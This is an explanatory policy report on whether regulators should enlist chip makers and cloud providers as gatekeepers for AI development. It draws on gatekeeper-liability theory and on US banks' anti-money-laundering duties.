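# Chip Firms and Cloud Providers as Gatekeepers for AI Regulators

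## What does it mean to make chip firms and cloud providers gatekeepers?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need a lot of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, often tens of thousands in a single data centre. A few firms sell these chips, and a limited number of cloud companies rent out access to them over the internet. Both kinds of firm are compute providers. Nvidia is one because it sells chips, and Amazon is one mainly because it rents out access to them.

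Governments could require compute providers to find out who their AI customers are, keep records on them, report suspicious ones and refuse service to some, much as anti-money-laundering laws require of banks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for a scheme of this kind. It proposes the scheme as a supplement to the rules on AI developers, because regulators often have only the developers' own reports to go on and developers have growing reasons to distort them.

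### From chip design to AI model

The supply chain begins with a chip designer. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Designers usually hire another company to manufacture their chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), for instance, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

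The finished chips go next to a server maker, which builds them into machines, and sometimes a distributor then resells the machines. So the chip designer may never deal directly with the company that will run its chips. The notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explain that Nvidia and its rivals record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server maker. A legislature that wanted chip firms to identify their customers would have to specify which customer it meant.

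The machines go into a data centre, whose operator supplies the power, cooling and network connections. Some operators use the capacity themselves, while cloud providers rent it to customers, who use the chips remotely. The industry calls the largest operators hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and, on some lists, Oracle). Newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips are called neoclouds, and CoreWeave is a prominent example.

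The AI developer is at the far end, using the chips to train models and then run them for the public. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others.

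Firms often operate at more than one link of this chain. Google designs chips, owns the data centres that hold them, rents some of the capacity to outsiders and trains its own Gemini models on some of the rest. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and re-rents it to its own customers. Meta owns a very large stock of chips and has no cloud business, but it also rents capacity from Google and CoreWeave. A duty that applied only to dealings with outside customers would therefore miss a good deal of AI development. Heim and colleagues would also count internal use, so that a technology company could not escape oversight by using its own data centres.

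### How few suppliers there are

Nvidia has around 80% of the global market for high-end data-centre chips, according to industry estimates cited in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026). Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share of all AI compute at just over 60%, using data to January 2026. That share is lower because the total includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Manufacturing is also concentrated. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking business in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan, though that share covers chips of every kind.

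Market share in the data-centre layer can be measured by who owns the computing power or by who rents it out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the rental market, Amazon had 28% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, a total of 63%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. That total has barely changed since 2023. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives 61%, 62% and 63% for the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025. These rental figures cover ordinary business computing as well as AI, but Epoch AI thinks the same three companies are almost certainly the largest AI clouds too.

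Nvidia is less dominant in China, where its share of the market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 while Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Washington cannot realistically enlist Huawei as a gatekeeper. Nvidia's lead may shrink elsewhere too. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan Asset Management calculated that Nvidia took 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025 but has only 39% of the computing infrastructure that leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted to buy, as reported in Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026). Past revenue and future contracts are different measures, so the actual drop may be smaller. If Nvidia's share does fall, a duty on Nvidia alone would cover less and less of the computing used for frontier AI. But the most likely alternative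 suppliers are Google and Amazon, so a regulator would still be dealing with a handful of large American companies.

### Four tasks for a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a third party that can stop misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. An airline, for example, has to check who its passengers are, keep a record of them and deny boarding in certain cases. It has no part in a dangerous passenger's plans, but it can stop him by refusing him the seat he needs. Gatekeeper liability is the legal penalty for a third party that fails to stop or report another's misconduct. It works only under certain conditions, which the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out.

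A compute provider could have four such tasks, each giving it more power over its customers than the one before. The mildest is verifying identity. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires the provider to establish who is opening the account and, in most versions, who the beneficial owner is, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. This lets the provider question customers and make them wait for an answer, so an honest customer loses some time.

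Keeping records goes further, because it lets a provider tell an investigator, months after an incident, which customer used how many chips and when. Providers already store much of this information for billing, but the law would specify what they must keep and for how long. The records are sensitive because they reveal the size and timing of an AI developer's training runs. Competitors would like to know this, and the largest cloud providers have AI divisions of their own.

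Heim and colleagues distinguish reporting, in which a provider sends information to the authorities, from record keeping. They would often have the provider keep its data until the authorities use a warrant or some other legal power to obtain it. They make an exception for cases such as a very large training run, which a regulator may want to know about without having to ask. How much power a reporting duty gives the provider depends on what triggers it. If the trigger is a fixed amount of compute, the provider only has to measure usage, but if it is suspicion, employees of a private company decide which customers the government will look into.

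The last task is to refuse service or cut it off. Heim and colleagues' examples include denying compute to a developer that lacks a required licence, declining to host a model that breaks the rules, and shutting down an AI system that has started to behave like a computer worm. A developer that owns almost no hardware could hardly survive losing its cloud accounts, and it might lose them before any court had looked at the case. The provider's role depends on who makes the decision. Rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have let the government itself order a cloud provider to close a foreign customer's account (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). A law that penalised providers for serving customers they ought to have distrusted would instead leave providers to decide whom to refuse.

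Chip firms and cloud providers have different opportunities to do all this. A chip firm has its best chance before it sells the chips, when it can check the buyer and refuse the sale. After that, the buyer has the chips. A cloud provider deals with its customer for as long as the customer keeps computing, can see how much computing the customer uses, and can cut off access at any point. This is why Heim and colleagues regard oversight through the cloud as more precise than restrictions on chip sales.

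### Why regulators like the idea, and why it is in dispute

A regulator that tried to watch every AI developer would have to track a growing number of them. Developers are hard to count, but there are reasons to think their number is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and most of it probably does not go to the frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced models. Many more companies can now afford a training run that only a few could afford three years ago. There are still only a few suppliers of compute, and each serves many developers, so a regulator could see a large part of the field through them.

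A government can also find, count and restrict access to large clusters of chips more easily than it can data or ideas. Cloud companies already collect names, addresses and payment details when they open accounts, and they can see when a customer starts using computing capacity on a large scale. But they mostly cannot see what the customer is training or how it tests the result. Allison and Triolo expect that providers would have to ask the customer for this information, which would bring back some of the reliance on self-reporting that the scheme was supposed to reduce.

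Heim and colleagues also hold that only a small number of organisations have the resources to build frontier systems, and they count this in the scheme's favour because nearly all cloud customers would escape scrutiny. But this also weakens their argument, because a regulator can approach so few developers directly. For those companies, a compute provider is useful mainly as a second source for checking what they say about themselves. The case for gatekeepers is stronger for developers that regulators don't yet know about, such as a new company that rents a great many chips without telling anyone what they are for.

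The role is disputed mainly because the supplier would be policing the customers it depends on for revenue. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, including $60.1 billion from hyperscalers (Tunguz, 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*). According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Cutting off one of them would cost the company many billions of dollars.

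Nvidia is also exposed to its smaller customers through guarantees. As of July 2026, it had disclosed as much as $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments for new data centres, according to a press tally cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. These include promises to pay the landlord if a tenant defaults on its lease. If Nvidia refused chips to a neocloud whose lease it had guaranteed, it might lose the sale and then have to pay the rent. It also holds shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

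A regulator would also have to worry that cloud providers would be too lenient or too strict. They want the rental income, which gives them a reason to overlook violations. Google also competes with some of the developers that rent from it, including Anthropic, which gives it a reason to be stricter with them than the facts warrant.

### Export controls and AI safety are different purposes

Much of the existing law in this area is export control law, which restricts sending particular goods, software or technology to particular countries or buyers, or for particular uses. An export licence is government permission for a transaction that these controls would otherwise forbid. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules that cover AI chips, decides on licence applications and pursues violators.

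In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies, and it widened the ban a year later. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from a cloud provider. BIS (2026) gave the closing of that route as the purpose of its remote access rule of November 2026, which requires licences for chips in data centres serving certain foreign customers. (The agency's statement speaks of "super intelligence", the term US federal documents now use for AI.)

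Export controls are meant to keep a technology away from foreign adversaries. People often confuse this purpose with finding dangerous AI development, whoever is doing it, because the same firms and customer files would serve both. Suppose a cloud provider has two customers: a Chinese-owned company that wants to train a model to read hospital scans, and an American start-up, with its paperwork in order, whose model is learning to design pathogens. The Chinese-owned company may well need a licence, however harmless its work. The start-up is the one that matters for safety, but a nationality check would not flag it.

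The two purposes also call for different information. For export control, the provider has to know where the customer and its parent company are headquartered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule as applying this test, along with a condition that the data centre supply "significant" compute. For safety, the provider has to know what the customer is building, how large it is and what tests it has been through, facts that providers mostly lack today.

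US policy has sometimes combined these purposes. Allison and Triolo found that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was meant to hinder foreign hackers who rent American servers for attacks, stop Chinese companies from evading the chip controls, and watch for wider dangers from advanced AI. The proposal covered only foreign customers, which suits the first two aims well enough but leaves most of the third unmet, since many leading developers are American. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the duties to domestic customers whose compute use reaches frontier AI levels.

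## When does it make sense to hold a third party responsible for stopping misconduct?

The law usually deters misconduct by punishing whoever commits it. Punishing somebody else for failing to prevent it needs a separate justification. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set out the framework that many later writers start from. He asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants.

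Kraakman reserved the term "gatekeeper liability" for cases where a third party can disrupt misconduct by withholding its cooperation. For example, a listed American company cannot release its annual report until an accountant signs it, so an accountant who refuses can hold up a fraud. A whistleblower only reports misconduct and leaves the authorities to act. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, reads Kraakman as separating gatekeepers from whistleblowers on this ground. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, instead treats whistleblowing as one of a gatekeeper's possible roles. He takes two more roles from Kraakman's article: the bouncer, who turns people away on simple grounds, and the chaperone, who knows a client well and monitors what it does.

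A compute provider acts as a whistleblower if it must report customers, and as a gatekeeper in the narrow sense if it must refuse to serve them. A customer can carry on after being reported if the authorities do nothing, but after being refused it needs another supplier.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman gave four conditions for enlisting a gatekeeper, which Zittrain quotes in full:

1. There is serious misconduct that "practicable penalties cannot deter". If fines or prison terms are enough to put off the wrongdoer, there is no need to involve anyone else.
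2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are "missing or inadequate". A bank checks a borrower's income to protect its own money, and no law has to tell it to.
3. The gatekeepers "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers would prefer and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to "detect misconduct at reasonable cost".

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people, since a gatekeeper's duties can strain its relationship with everyone it serves. For instance, a client who knows that his lawyer may have to act against him will probably tell the lawyer less.

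A gatekeeper may be able to stop misconduct but unwilling to do so. An accountant, for example, can always refuse to sign, but he may not want to lose the client. Laby's *Differentiating Gatekeepers* describes the traditional assumption that a gatekeeper will stop misconduct if its expected liability or loss of reputation is larger than the fees at stake. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that this can fail because gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing.

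### How strict should the liability be?

A legislature that enlists gatekeepers must also decide when they have to pay for a customer's misconduct. Under strict liability, a gatekeeper pays however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Under a knowledge standard, it pays only if it knew of the misconduct or, in a common version, had reason to know.

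Economists generally favour strict liability for the wrongdoers themselves. A factory that has to pay for all the pollution damage it causes will keep adding filters until the next one would cost more than the damage it prevents. The court only has to measure the damage, not the price of filters. Hamdani (2002) argued in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* that the same rule makes a third party too cautious, because it pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University, whose students were using its network to swap music through the file-sharing service Napster. Yale blocked Napster immediately. It lost very little by doing so, but its students lost any legitimate use they had for the service.

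Hamdani illustrates the problem with a company that hosts a customer's photographs for a fixed fee and can screen them in two ways. The looser method leaves 95% of the photographs online and costs the host 70 per photograph in monitoring and expected liability. The stricter method leaves 85% online and costs the host 60. A photograph is worth 200 to the customer, so the customer gets 190 on average from the looser method and 170 from the stricter one. Net of the host's costs, the looser method is better overall, by 120 to 110. But the host will choose the stricter one, because it saves 10 and the customer bears the loss of 20. In principle the customer could pay the host to be less strict, but Hamdani doubts this would often work, since customers can't easily see how strictly a host is screening, and a host that had promised leniency would look bad in court.

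Strict liability can also raise prices enough to drive away honest customers while wrongdoers stay. In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider has 100 customers, including two wrongdoers it cannot tell from the rest. Each customer pays $100,000 a year, of which $10,000 is profit, and each wrongdoer will cause $2 million of harm. The provider expects to pay $4 million a year in damages, or $40,000 per customer, so it raises its price to $140,000. Suppose 49 of the 98 honest customers leave because the service is worth only $120,000 to them. The two wrongdoers stay because they expect to gain far more than the extra $40,000. The provider must now spread the $4 million over 51 customers, which raises the price to about $178,000. The remaining 49 honest customers stay because the service is worth $290,000 to them, and the wrongdoers stay too. The provider has lost half its honest customers,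 and the harm is still $4 million.

Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* that when liability leads gatekeepers to raise their prices, the increase may drive out only law-abiding clients. But he also notes that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients and stop those who break the law.

But a provider that monitors its customers will still weigh only its own gains and losses. Suppose the same provider, still charging $100,000, finds that one of the customers who value the service at $290,000 has an obscure owner and a 3% chance of being a wrongdoer. The provider refuses to serve this customer because the expected liability is $60,000 and the profit is only $10,000. If the customer is honest, however, serving it creates a gain of $200,000, which is the service's value to the customer minus the $90,000 it costs to supply. Allowing for the 3% risk, the expected gain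 is $194,000, more than three times the expected harm. The provider would turn away any customer with a risk above 0.5%, but counting the customer's gain as well would raise that threshold to about 9%. The provider could charge risky customers more instead of refusing them, but it would have to estimate each one's risk and negotiate a separate price.

Hamdani considers one remedy that keeps strict liability but reduces the penalty. He thinks this works only where the gatekeeper loses income with every item it removes, as an auction site does when it takes a percentage of each sale. A cloud provider is closer to the auction site than to Yale, because it loses rent when it turns a customer away. In the example, though, the provider's profit is only a twentieth of the total gain, so the penalty would have to fall from $2 million to roughly $100,000. The right reduction would be different for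 a customer with more or less to gain.

A negligence rule avoids much of this. Suppose the law requires a check that costs $5,000 per customer, catches one of the two wrongdoers and clears every honest customer. A provider that carries out the check owes nothing for the wrongdoer it misses. Its price rises to about $105,000, no honest customer leaves, and the harm falls by half. The other wrongdoer's victims must bear their losses or try to recover them from him.

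The difficulty is deciding how much checking is enough. Under negligence, a court decides this after the event. Hamdani also describes an alternative called monitoring regulation, where a regulator specifies the checks in advance. This looks like the better choice for compute providers, because a court would have few earlier cases to go by, and a provider that could not predict the court's view would probably refuse customers when in doubt.

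Two American court cases about online defamation show how a knowledge standard can discourage companies from checking for misconduct. As Zittrain recounts, a court in 1991 treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller. It was not liable for a newsletter in its library because it had no reason to know that the newsletter was defamatory. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy, a rival service, like a newspaper publisher, which is liable for whatever it prints. The court did so because Prodigy had presented itself as a family service and screened its bulletin boards for objectionable material. It accepted that Prodigy might want to become more passive in future. Congress overrode the decision by statute, but a cloud provider liable only for what it actually knew would have a similar incentive. It could skip the $5,000 check and avoid liability. Adding "or should have known" to the standard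 would prevent this, but a court would again have to decide how much checking was enough.

### Large firms as enforcers

Kraakman had professionals such as lawyers and accountants in mind. Van Loo describes a newer practice, in which American regulators order some of the country's largest companies to police other businesses. These companies must write inspection rights into their contracts and pressure or punish partners that break the rules. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department required BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms for environmental compliance.

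His other cases include Facebook, which has to monitor the privacy safeguards of the outside developers whose apps use its platform. In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about how the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had gained access to millions of users' accounts. The main issue was Facebook's failure to restrain such outsiders.

Van Loo argues that companies like BP and Facebook have more power over the firms they oversee than traditional gatekeepers do. An earlier Federal Trade Commission order required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor could refuse, but Facebook could then take its business elsewhere. BP, by contrast, is a customer of the firms it audits, so it is the one that can leave. Facebook doesn't pay app developers, but they depend on its platform. Van Loo considers this use of companies as gatekeepers too new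 for firm conclusions about its merits, and he worries about how the public could hold them to account.

Compute providers resemble both the auditor and BP. Like the auditor, they take money from the firms they would have to check. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira (2024) describe how this affects outside advisers on legal compliance, who want to seem diligent to the public but lenient to the managers who hire them. But compute providers, like Facebook, also control something their customers can't do without. Which of these matters more depends largely on the size of the customer. A small cloud company that needs Nvidia's chips can't easily refuse to answer Nvidia's questions, but Nvidia is in a weak position with its few largest customers, some of which design their own chips.

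### Do compute providers meet the conditions?

The customer's size matters for most of Kraakman's conditions too. A large AI developer is well known and has plenty of money and offices that an inspector can visit. Other customers are unknown to the regulator or beyond its reach, such as a new company hiding behind a shell company or a firm in a country that will not cooperate.

Penalties can deter large AI developers. Hamdani justified holding internet companies liable partly because their users were hard to identify and often too poor to pay damages, but neither is true of a company like OpenAI. A regulator can fine such a developer, inspect it or forbid it to release a model. Fines are not enough when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay more than it has. That is a good reason to check the developer's work beforehand, but the regulator knows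 who the developer is and can inspect it directly.

Penalties work much less well on hidden or foreign customers, because a regulator can't fine a company it hasn't found and may never collect from one abroad. Inability to pay is less of a problem here than in Hamdani's cases, since anyone who rents thousands of AI chips must have money or a rich backer. This part of the test gives the same answer for chip firms and cloud providers, because it depends only on the wrongdoer. It also applies only if there is a rule to break. For many foreign customers, export controls are such a rule. For AI safety, a legislature would have to say which training runs are forbidden before it could blame a provider for supporting one.

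Cloud providers and chip firms have private incentives to screen customers, but mainly to make sure they get paid. A cloud provider checks for stolen credit cards, and a chip firm that guarantees a customer's lease wants to know whether the customer can pay the rent. Neither loses money directly when a customer that pays its bills builds something dangerous. Their reputations would probably suffer most if that customer were a famous developer, because the press would name its suppliers. Few people would ever learn who had rented chips to an obscure customer. Kraakman's condition of weak private incentives therefore holds for both kinds of provider, most clearly when the customer is hidden.

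The requirement that gatekeepers prevent misconduct, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has, is harder to meet. Large developers that own little hardware have few alternatives. If OpenAI's main cloud providers cut it off, most of its work would stop, because no other supplier is likely to have enough idle capacity to replace what it rents. But the providers might not be willing to cut it off. By the comparison that Laby describes, they would do so only if the penalty for serving such a customer exceeded many billions of dollars in rent.

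A provider would hardly notice the lost income from a small customer, so even a modest penalty could persuade it to refuse one. But the customer can go elsewhere. More than a third of the cloud market belongs to companies other than Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a customer that needs only a few hundred chips could try many of them. It could also split its work between several providers so that each saw only a part. Hamdani notes that a host with a reputation for lax checks may attract many users with unlawful intentions, which raises its liability costs and then its fees, so honest users move to stricter hosts. But a lax host in a country that doesn't impose such liability would gain customers without the extra costs.

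Chip firms can help close that gap, because cloud providers abroad need chips too. A government could forbid chip sales to any cloud company that does not check its customers, which would make the chip firm a gatekeeper over other gatekeepers. A chip firm has less control as a gatekeeper over AI developers, though, because a buyer it refuses may find the same chips through a reseller or rent them from a cloud provider, and a Chinese developer can also buy from Huawei.

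An imperfect barrier may still be worth having, depending on the aim. A policy meant to keep a foreign rival behind partly succeeds if the rival has to use worse chips or wait longer for good ones. But one provider that fails to check may be enough to defeat a policy meant to stop somebody from designing a pathogen.

### Developers that own their data centres

A developer with its own data centres, such as Google or Meta, doesn't need a cloud provider, so a cloud provider can't stop it. Extending the duties to a company's internal use, as Heim and colleagues propose, may be sensible, but it isn't gatekeeping as Kraakman defined it, because a third party must be someone other than the main wrongdoer. A law that required Google's cloud division to monitor Google's AI division would regulate Google directly.

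The chip firm is still a third party to a developer like Meta. It cannot switch off chips it has already delivered, but it can refuse to sell more, which would quickly shrink the developer's share of the world's AI compute. With the world's stock growing about 3.3-fold a year, a company that held 10% of it and could add nothing would hold about 3% a year later. A refusal would not affect the company's current models, but it would put its next ones at a disadvantage. Google designs its own chips, so the third party with the most power over it may be the company that manufactures them.

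This gap in the cloud providers' reach is less serious because most owners of the largest data centres are companies that a regulator can identify and fine. It is harder to deal with a developer that secretly builds its own cluster through resellers, or builds one in a country beyond the regulator's reach. No cloud provider deals with such a developer, and the chip firm may have dealt only with a server maker. Kraakman's condition is not met in this case, and penalties are also least likely to deter this kind of wrongdoer.

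### Telling honest customers from dishonest ones

Kraakman's remaining condition concerns the cost of detecting misconduct. Hamdani observed that internet companies can usually block a user easily but struggle to tell legitimate activity from illegitimate. The same is true of compute. A basic identity check adds little to what cloud providers already ask of a new customer. Finding out who ultimately owns the customer takes more work, and judging whether its model is dangerous is harder still.

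In Kraakman's terms, a cloud provider can act as a bouncer cheaply, but acting as a chaperone is more expensive. It is most likely to know a customer well enough to act as a chaperone when that customer is a large developer it deals with constantly, but a regulator could question such a developer directly. It has to act as a bouncer for its thousands of small customers, judging them by simple facts such as their address, their owner and how many chips they want. A chip firm is a bouncer for almost all its customers, because it knows who is buying and how much but may not know who will use the chips.

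Simple grounds for refusing service lead to mistakes, which mostly hurt small customers. Hamdani notes that a website owner quickly notices when its host removes something and can contest the removal, because the dispute has only two parties. A large AI developer could do the same, backed by lawyers and a contract worth billions. An honest start-up with an unusual ownership structure has much less bargaining power, and the provider has little reason to spend time on its case.

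Having many firms in the supply chain also makes gatekeeping harder. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud in the *Virginia Law Review*, criticises earlier writers for overlooking that several interdependent gatekeepers often work on the same transaction. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a small cloud company, which rents it to Microsoft, which rents it to the final user. Each firm could reasonably assume that another had done the checking. The small cloud company knows only that its customer is Microsoft, so requiring it to verify its immediate customer would not reveal the final user. A law would have to specify who is responsible for identifying the final user and require the others to pass on what they know.

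### Is the case stronger for hidden customers?

Kraakman's conditions support gatekeeping mainly for customers that a regulator can't find or reach. The first condition isn't met for a large, known developer, because the regulator can inspect and penalize it directly. There are still two good reasons to involve the developer's cloud provider. The developer might lie to the regulator, and the provider's records could expose the lie. The provider could also shut down a dangerous system within hours, while a fine may take years. Neither reason requires gatekeeper liability. The law could make the provider keep records and hand them over on demand, and could let an official or a court order it to cut off service. The provider would then face penalties for disobeying an order, and would not have to decide for itself whether its largest customer was breaking the law.

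Hidden customers require the provider to use its own judgement, because nobody else knows they exist. But smaller customers have more suppliers to choose from. Gatekeeping therefore looks most useful for customers in between, which need a large cluster that only a limited number of providers can supply but have not yet come to a regulator's attention. A duty that applied only above a certain amount of compute would target them and spare most honest small customers. Its effect would depend on how many of these in-between customers there are.

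## How do banks' anti-money-laundering duties work, and what have they achieved?

Anti-money-laundering (AML) duties require banks to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity. Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like honest income. Launderers usually need a bank account at some point, which gives banks a chance to stop them. American banks have had some of these duties for more than fifty years, so anyone who wants to impose similar duties on chip firms and cloud providers has a long record to examine.

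The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and to report cash transactions over $10,000. Banks file these currency transaction reports whether or not they suspect the customer. Congress added the other duties in stages, which are listed in *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act and collects the reports. A 1986 law made money laundering a federal crime and banned structuring, which means splitting up cash to stay below the $10,000 limit.

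In 1992 Congress required suspicious activity reports (SARs), the confidential reports a bank files when it suspects a crime. Investigators had wanted more information on suspicious transactions, according to FinCEN's timeline. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 strengthened customer identification and extended AML programmes to all financial institutions. A 2016 Treasury rule added a check on beneficial owners, which banks have had to carry out for new accounts since May 2018.

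Most other countries impose similar duties because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international standard-setter that the G7 founded in 1989. It issues 40 recommendations, its members inspect one another's systems, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. The recommendations aren't a treaty, but banks treat business with a listed country as riskier, so governments try hard to stay off the lists.

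### One customer's path through a bank

When a new company applies for an account at a US bank, the bank records the company's name, address and taxpayer number and checks them against documents or databases. It must also identify the company's beneficial owners. Federal bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). FFIEC's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers* requires the bank to identify one person who runs the company and everyone who owns at least 25% of it. If five people own 20% each, the bank has to identify only the person who runs the company.

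The bank must verify the identities of the people a company names as its owners. But it may take the company's word that they are the owners, unless it knows something that casts doubt on this. So a launderer can pass the check by paying someone with a clean record to pose as the owner. A bank may also rely on another financial institution's check of the same customer. The other institution must have a federal regulator and its own AML duties, and certify every year that it has an AML programme. A chain of chip resellers would need a similar rule.

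Next the bank builds a risk profile, which FFIEC describes as understanding the nature and purpose of the relationship. A dealer that expects about $40,000 a month in card payments would probably count as an ordinary risk. If it expected large sums in cash, the bank would ask more questions and watch the account more closely. In either case the bank has to keep monitoring the account, and it can compare later transactions with the profile.

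Most large banks use software to make these comparisons. Some systems apply fixed rules, while others compare a customer with its own past or with similar businesses. Suppose that in its fifth month the Ohio company deposits $9,200 in cash on nine days within two weeks, $82,800 in all, and wires the money abroad. No deposit triggers a currency transaction report. A filter that looked only for daily cash totals above $10,000 would miss the pattern. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* uses almost exactly this mistake as an example. A better filter adds up smaller deposits over a period such as 15 days.

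An alert from the software is only a reason to review the account, because an inheritance or the sale of a house can also trigger one. An employee does the review, may ask the company for invoices, and recommends whether to file a report. A designated employee or a committee then decides whether to file, which FFIEC calls "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank does not have to prove a crime or identify which one it was, since that is law enforcement's job.

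The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report transactions totaling at least $5,000 when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they meet one of three conditions. The money may come from crime, the customer may be trying to evade the reporting rules, or the transaction may have no apparent lawful purpose or be out of character for the customer. The third condition applies only if the bank can find no reasonable explanation. Because having "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to examine suspicious transactions.

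The bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The period runs from the day its reviewers conclude that the activity is suspicious, not from the day the alert appears. If the alert came on 3 March and the reviewers decided on 17 March, the 30-day deadline would be 16 April. If the laundering is still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. Otherwise, the timetable works for investigators who reconstruct the money trail later, but it is much too slow for anyone who wants to interrupt a transaction.

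The bank may not tell the company about the report. If somebody suing the bank demands a copy, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. In a joint statement of September 2026, regulators reminded banks that they may still discuss the underlying facts (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). A bank can ask where the cash came from, for instance, or explain that it closed an account over suspected fraud. The customer still can't contest a report it doesn't know about.

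Federal law protects a bank from civil liability for filing a suspicious activity report, even when it had no duty to file. A bank that fails to file a required report can face penalties, so it has a reason to report when in doubt.

A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) decides for itself whether to close the account, though examiners expect it to consider closure after repeated reports. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can watch it, and the bank may refuse. So a bank that files a SAR is acting only as a whistleblower, in Kraakman's sense, until it turns the customer away.

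A launderer can spread transactions across several banks so that each sees only part of the activity. Two information-sharing schemes address this. Under one, law enforcement can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for named suspects. Requests about 6,883 people and companies in fiscal year 2025 produced 64,259 positive responses, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Under the other, banks may share suspicions with one another. More than 65,000 suspicious activity reports that year mentioned such sharing, only about 1.4% of the total.

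In the last step, a supervisor examines the bank. Examiners concentrate on the bank's process and use individual reports mainly to test it. FFIEC tells them not to criticise a bank for missing one report if it followed a sound procedure, unless the failure was significant or in bad faith. This approach resembles Hamdani's monitoring regulation, and it depends on examiners noticing when the procedure is poor. For example, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* tells examiners to look for banks that limit the number of alerts to what their existing staff can handle.

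### Who uses the reports

By FinCEN's count, financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) cites a lower FinCEN total of 4.1 million SARs for the calendar year, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million. Both counts are rising, but the difference in dates can't plausibly explain the whole gap between them, because the two periods overlap by nine months.

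The ten firms that filed the most SARs accounted for about 45% of the total in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

How useful these reports appear depends a good deal on the survey question. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 banks about how often their reports led law enforcement to contact them. Among the banks that kept track, the median was 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs). The institute is a lobby group funded by large banks, which would like to file fewer reports.

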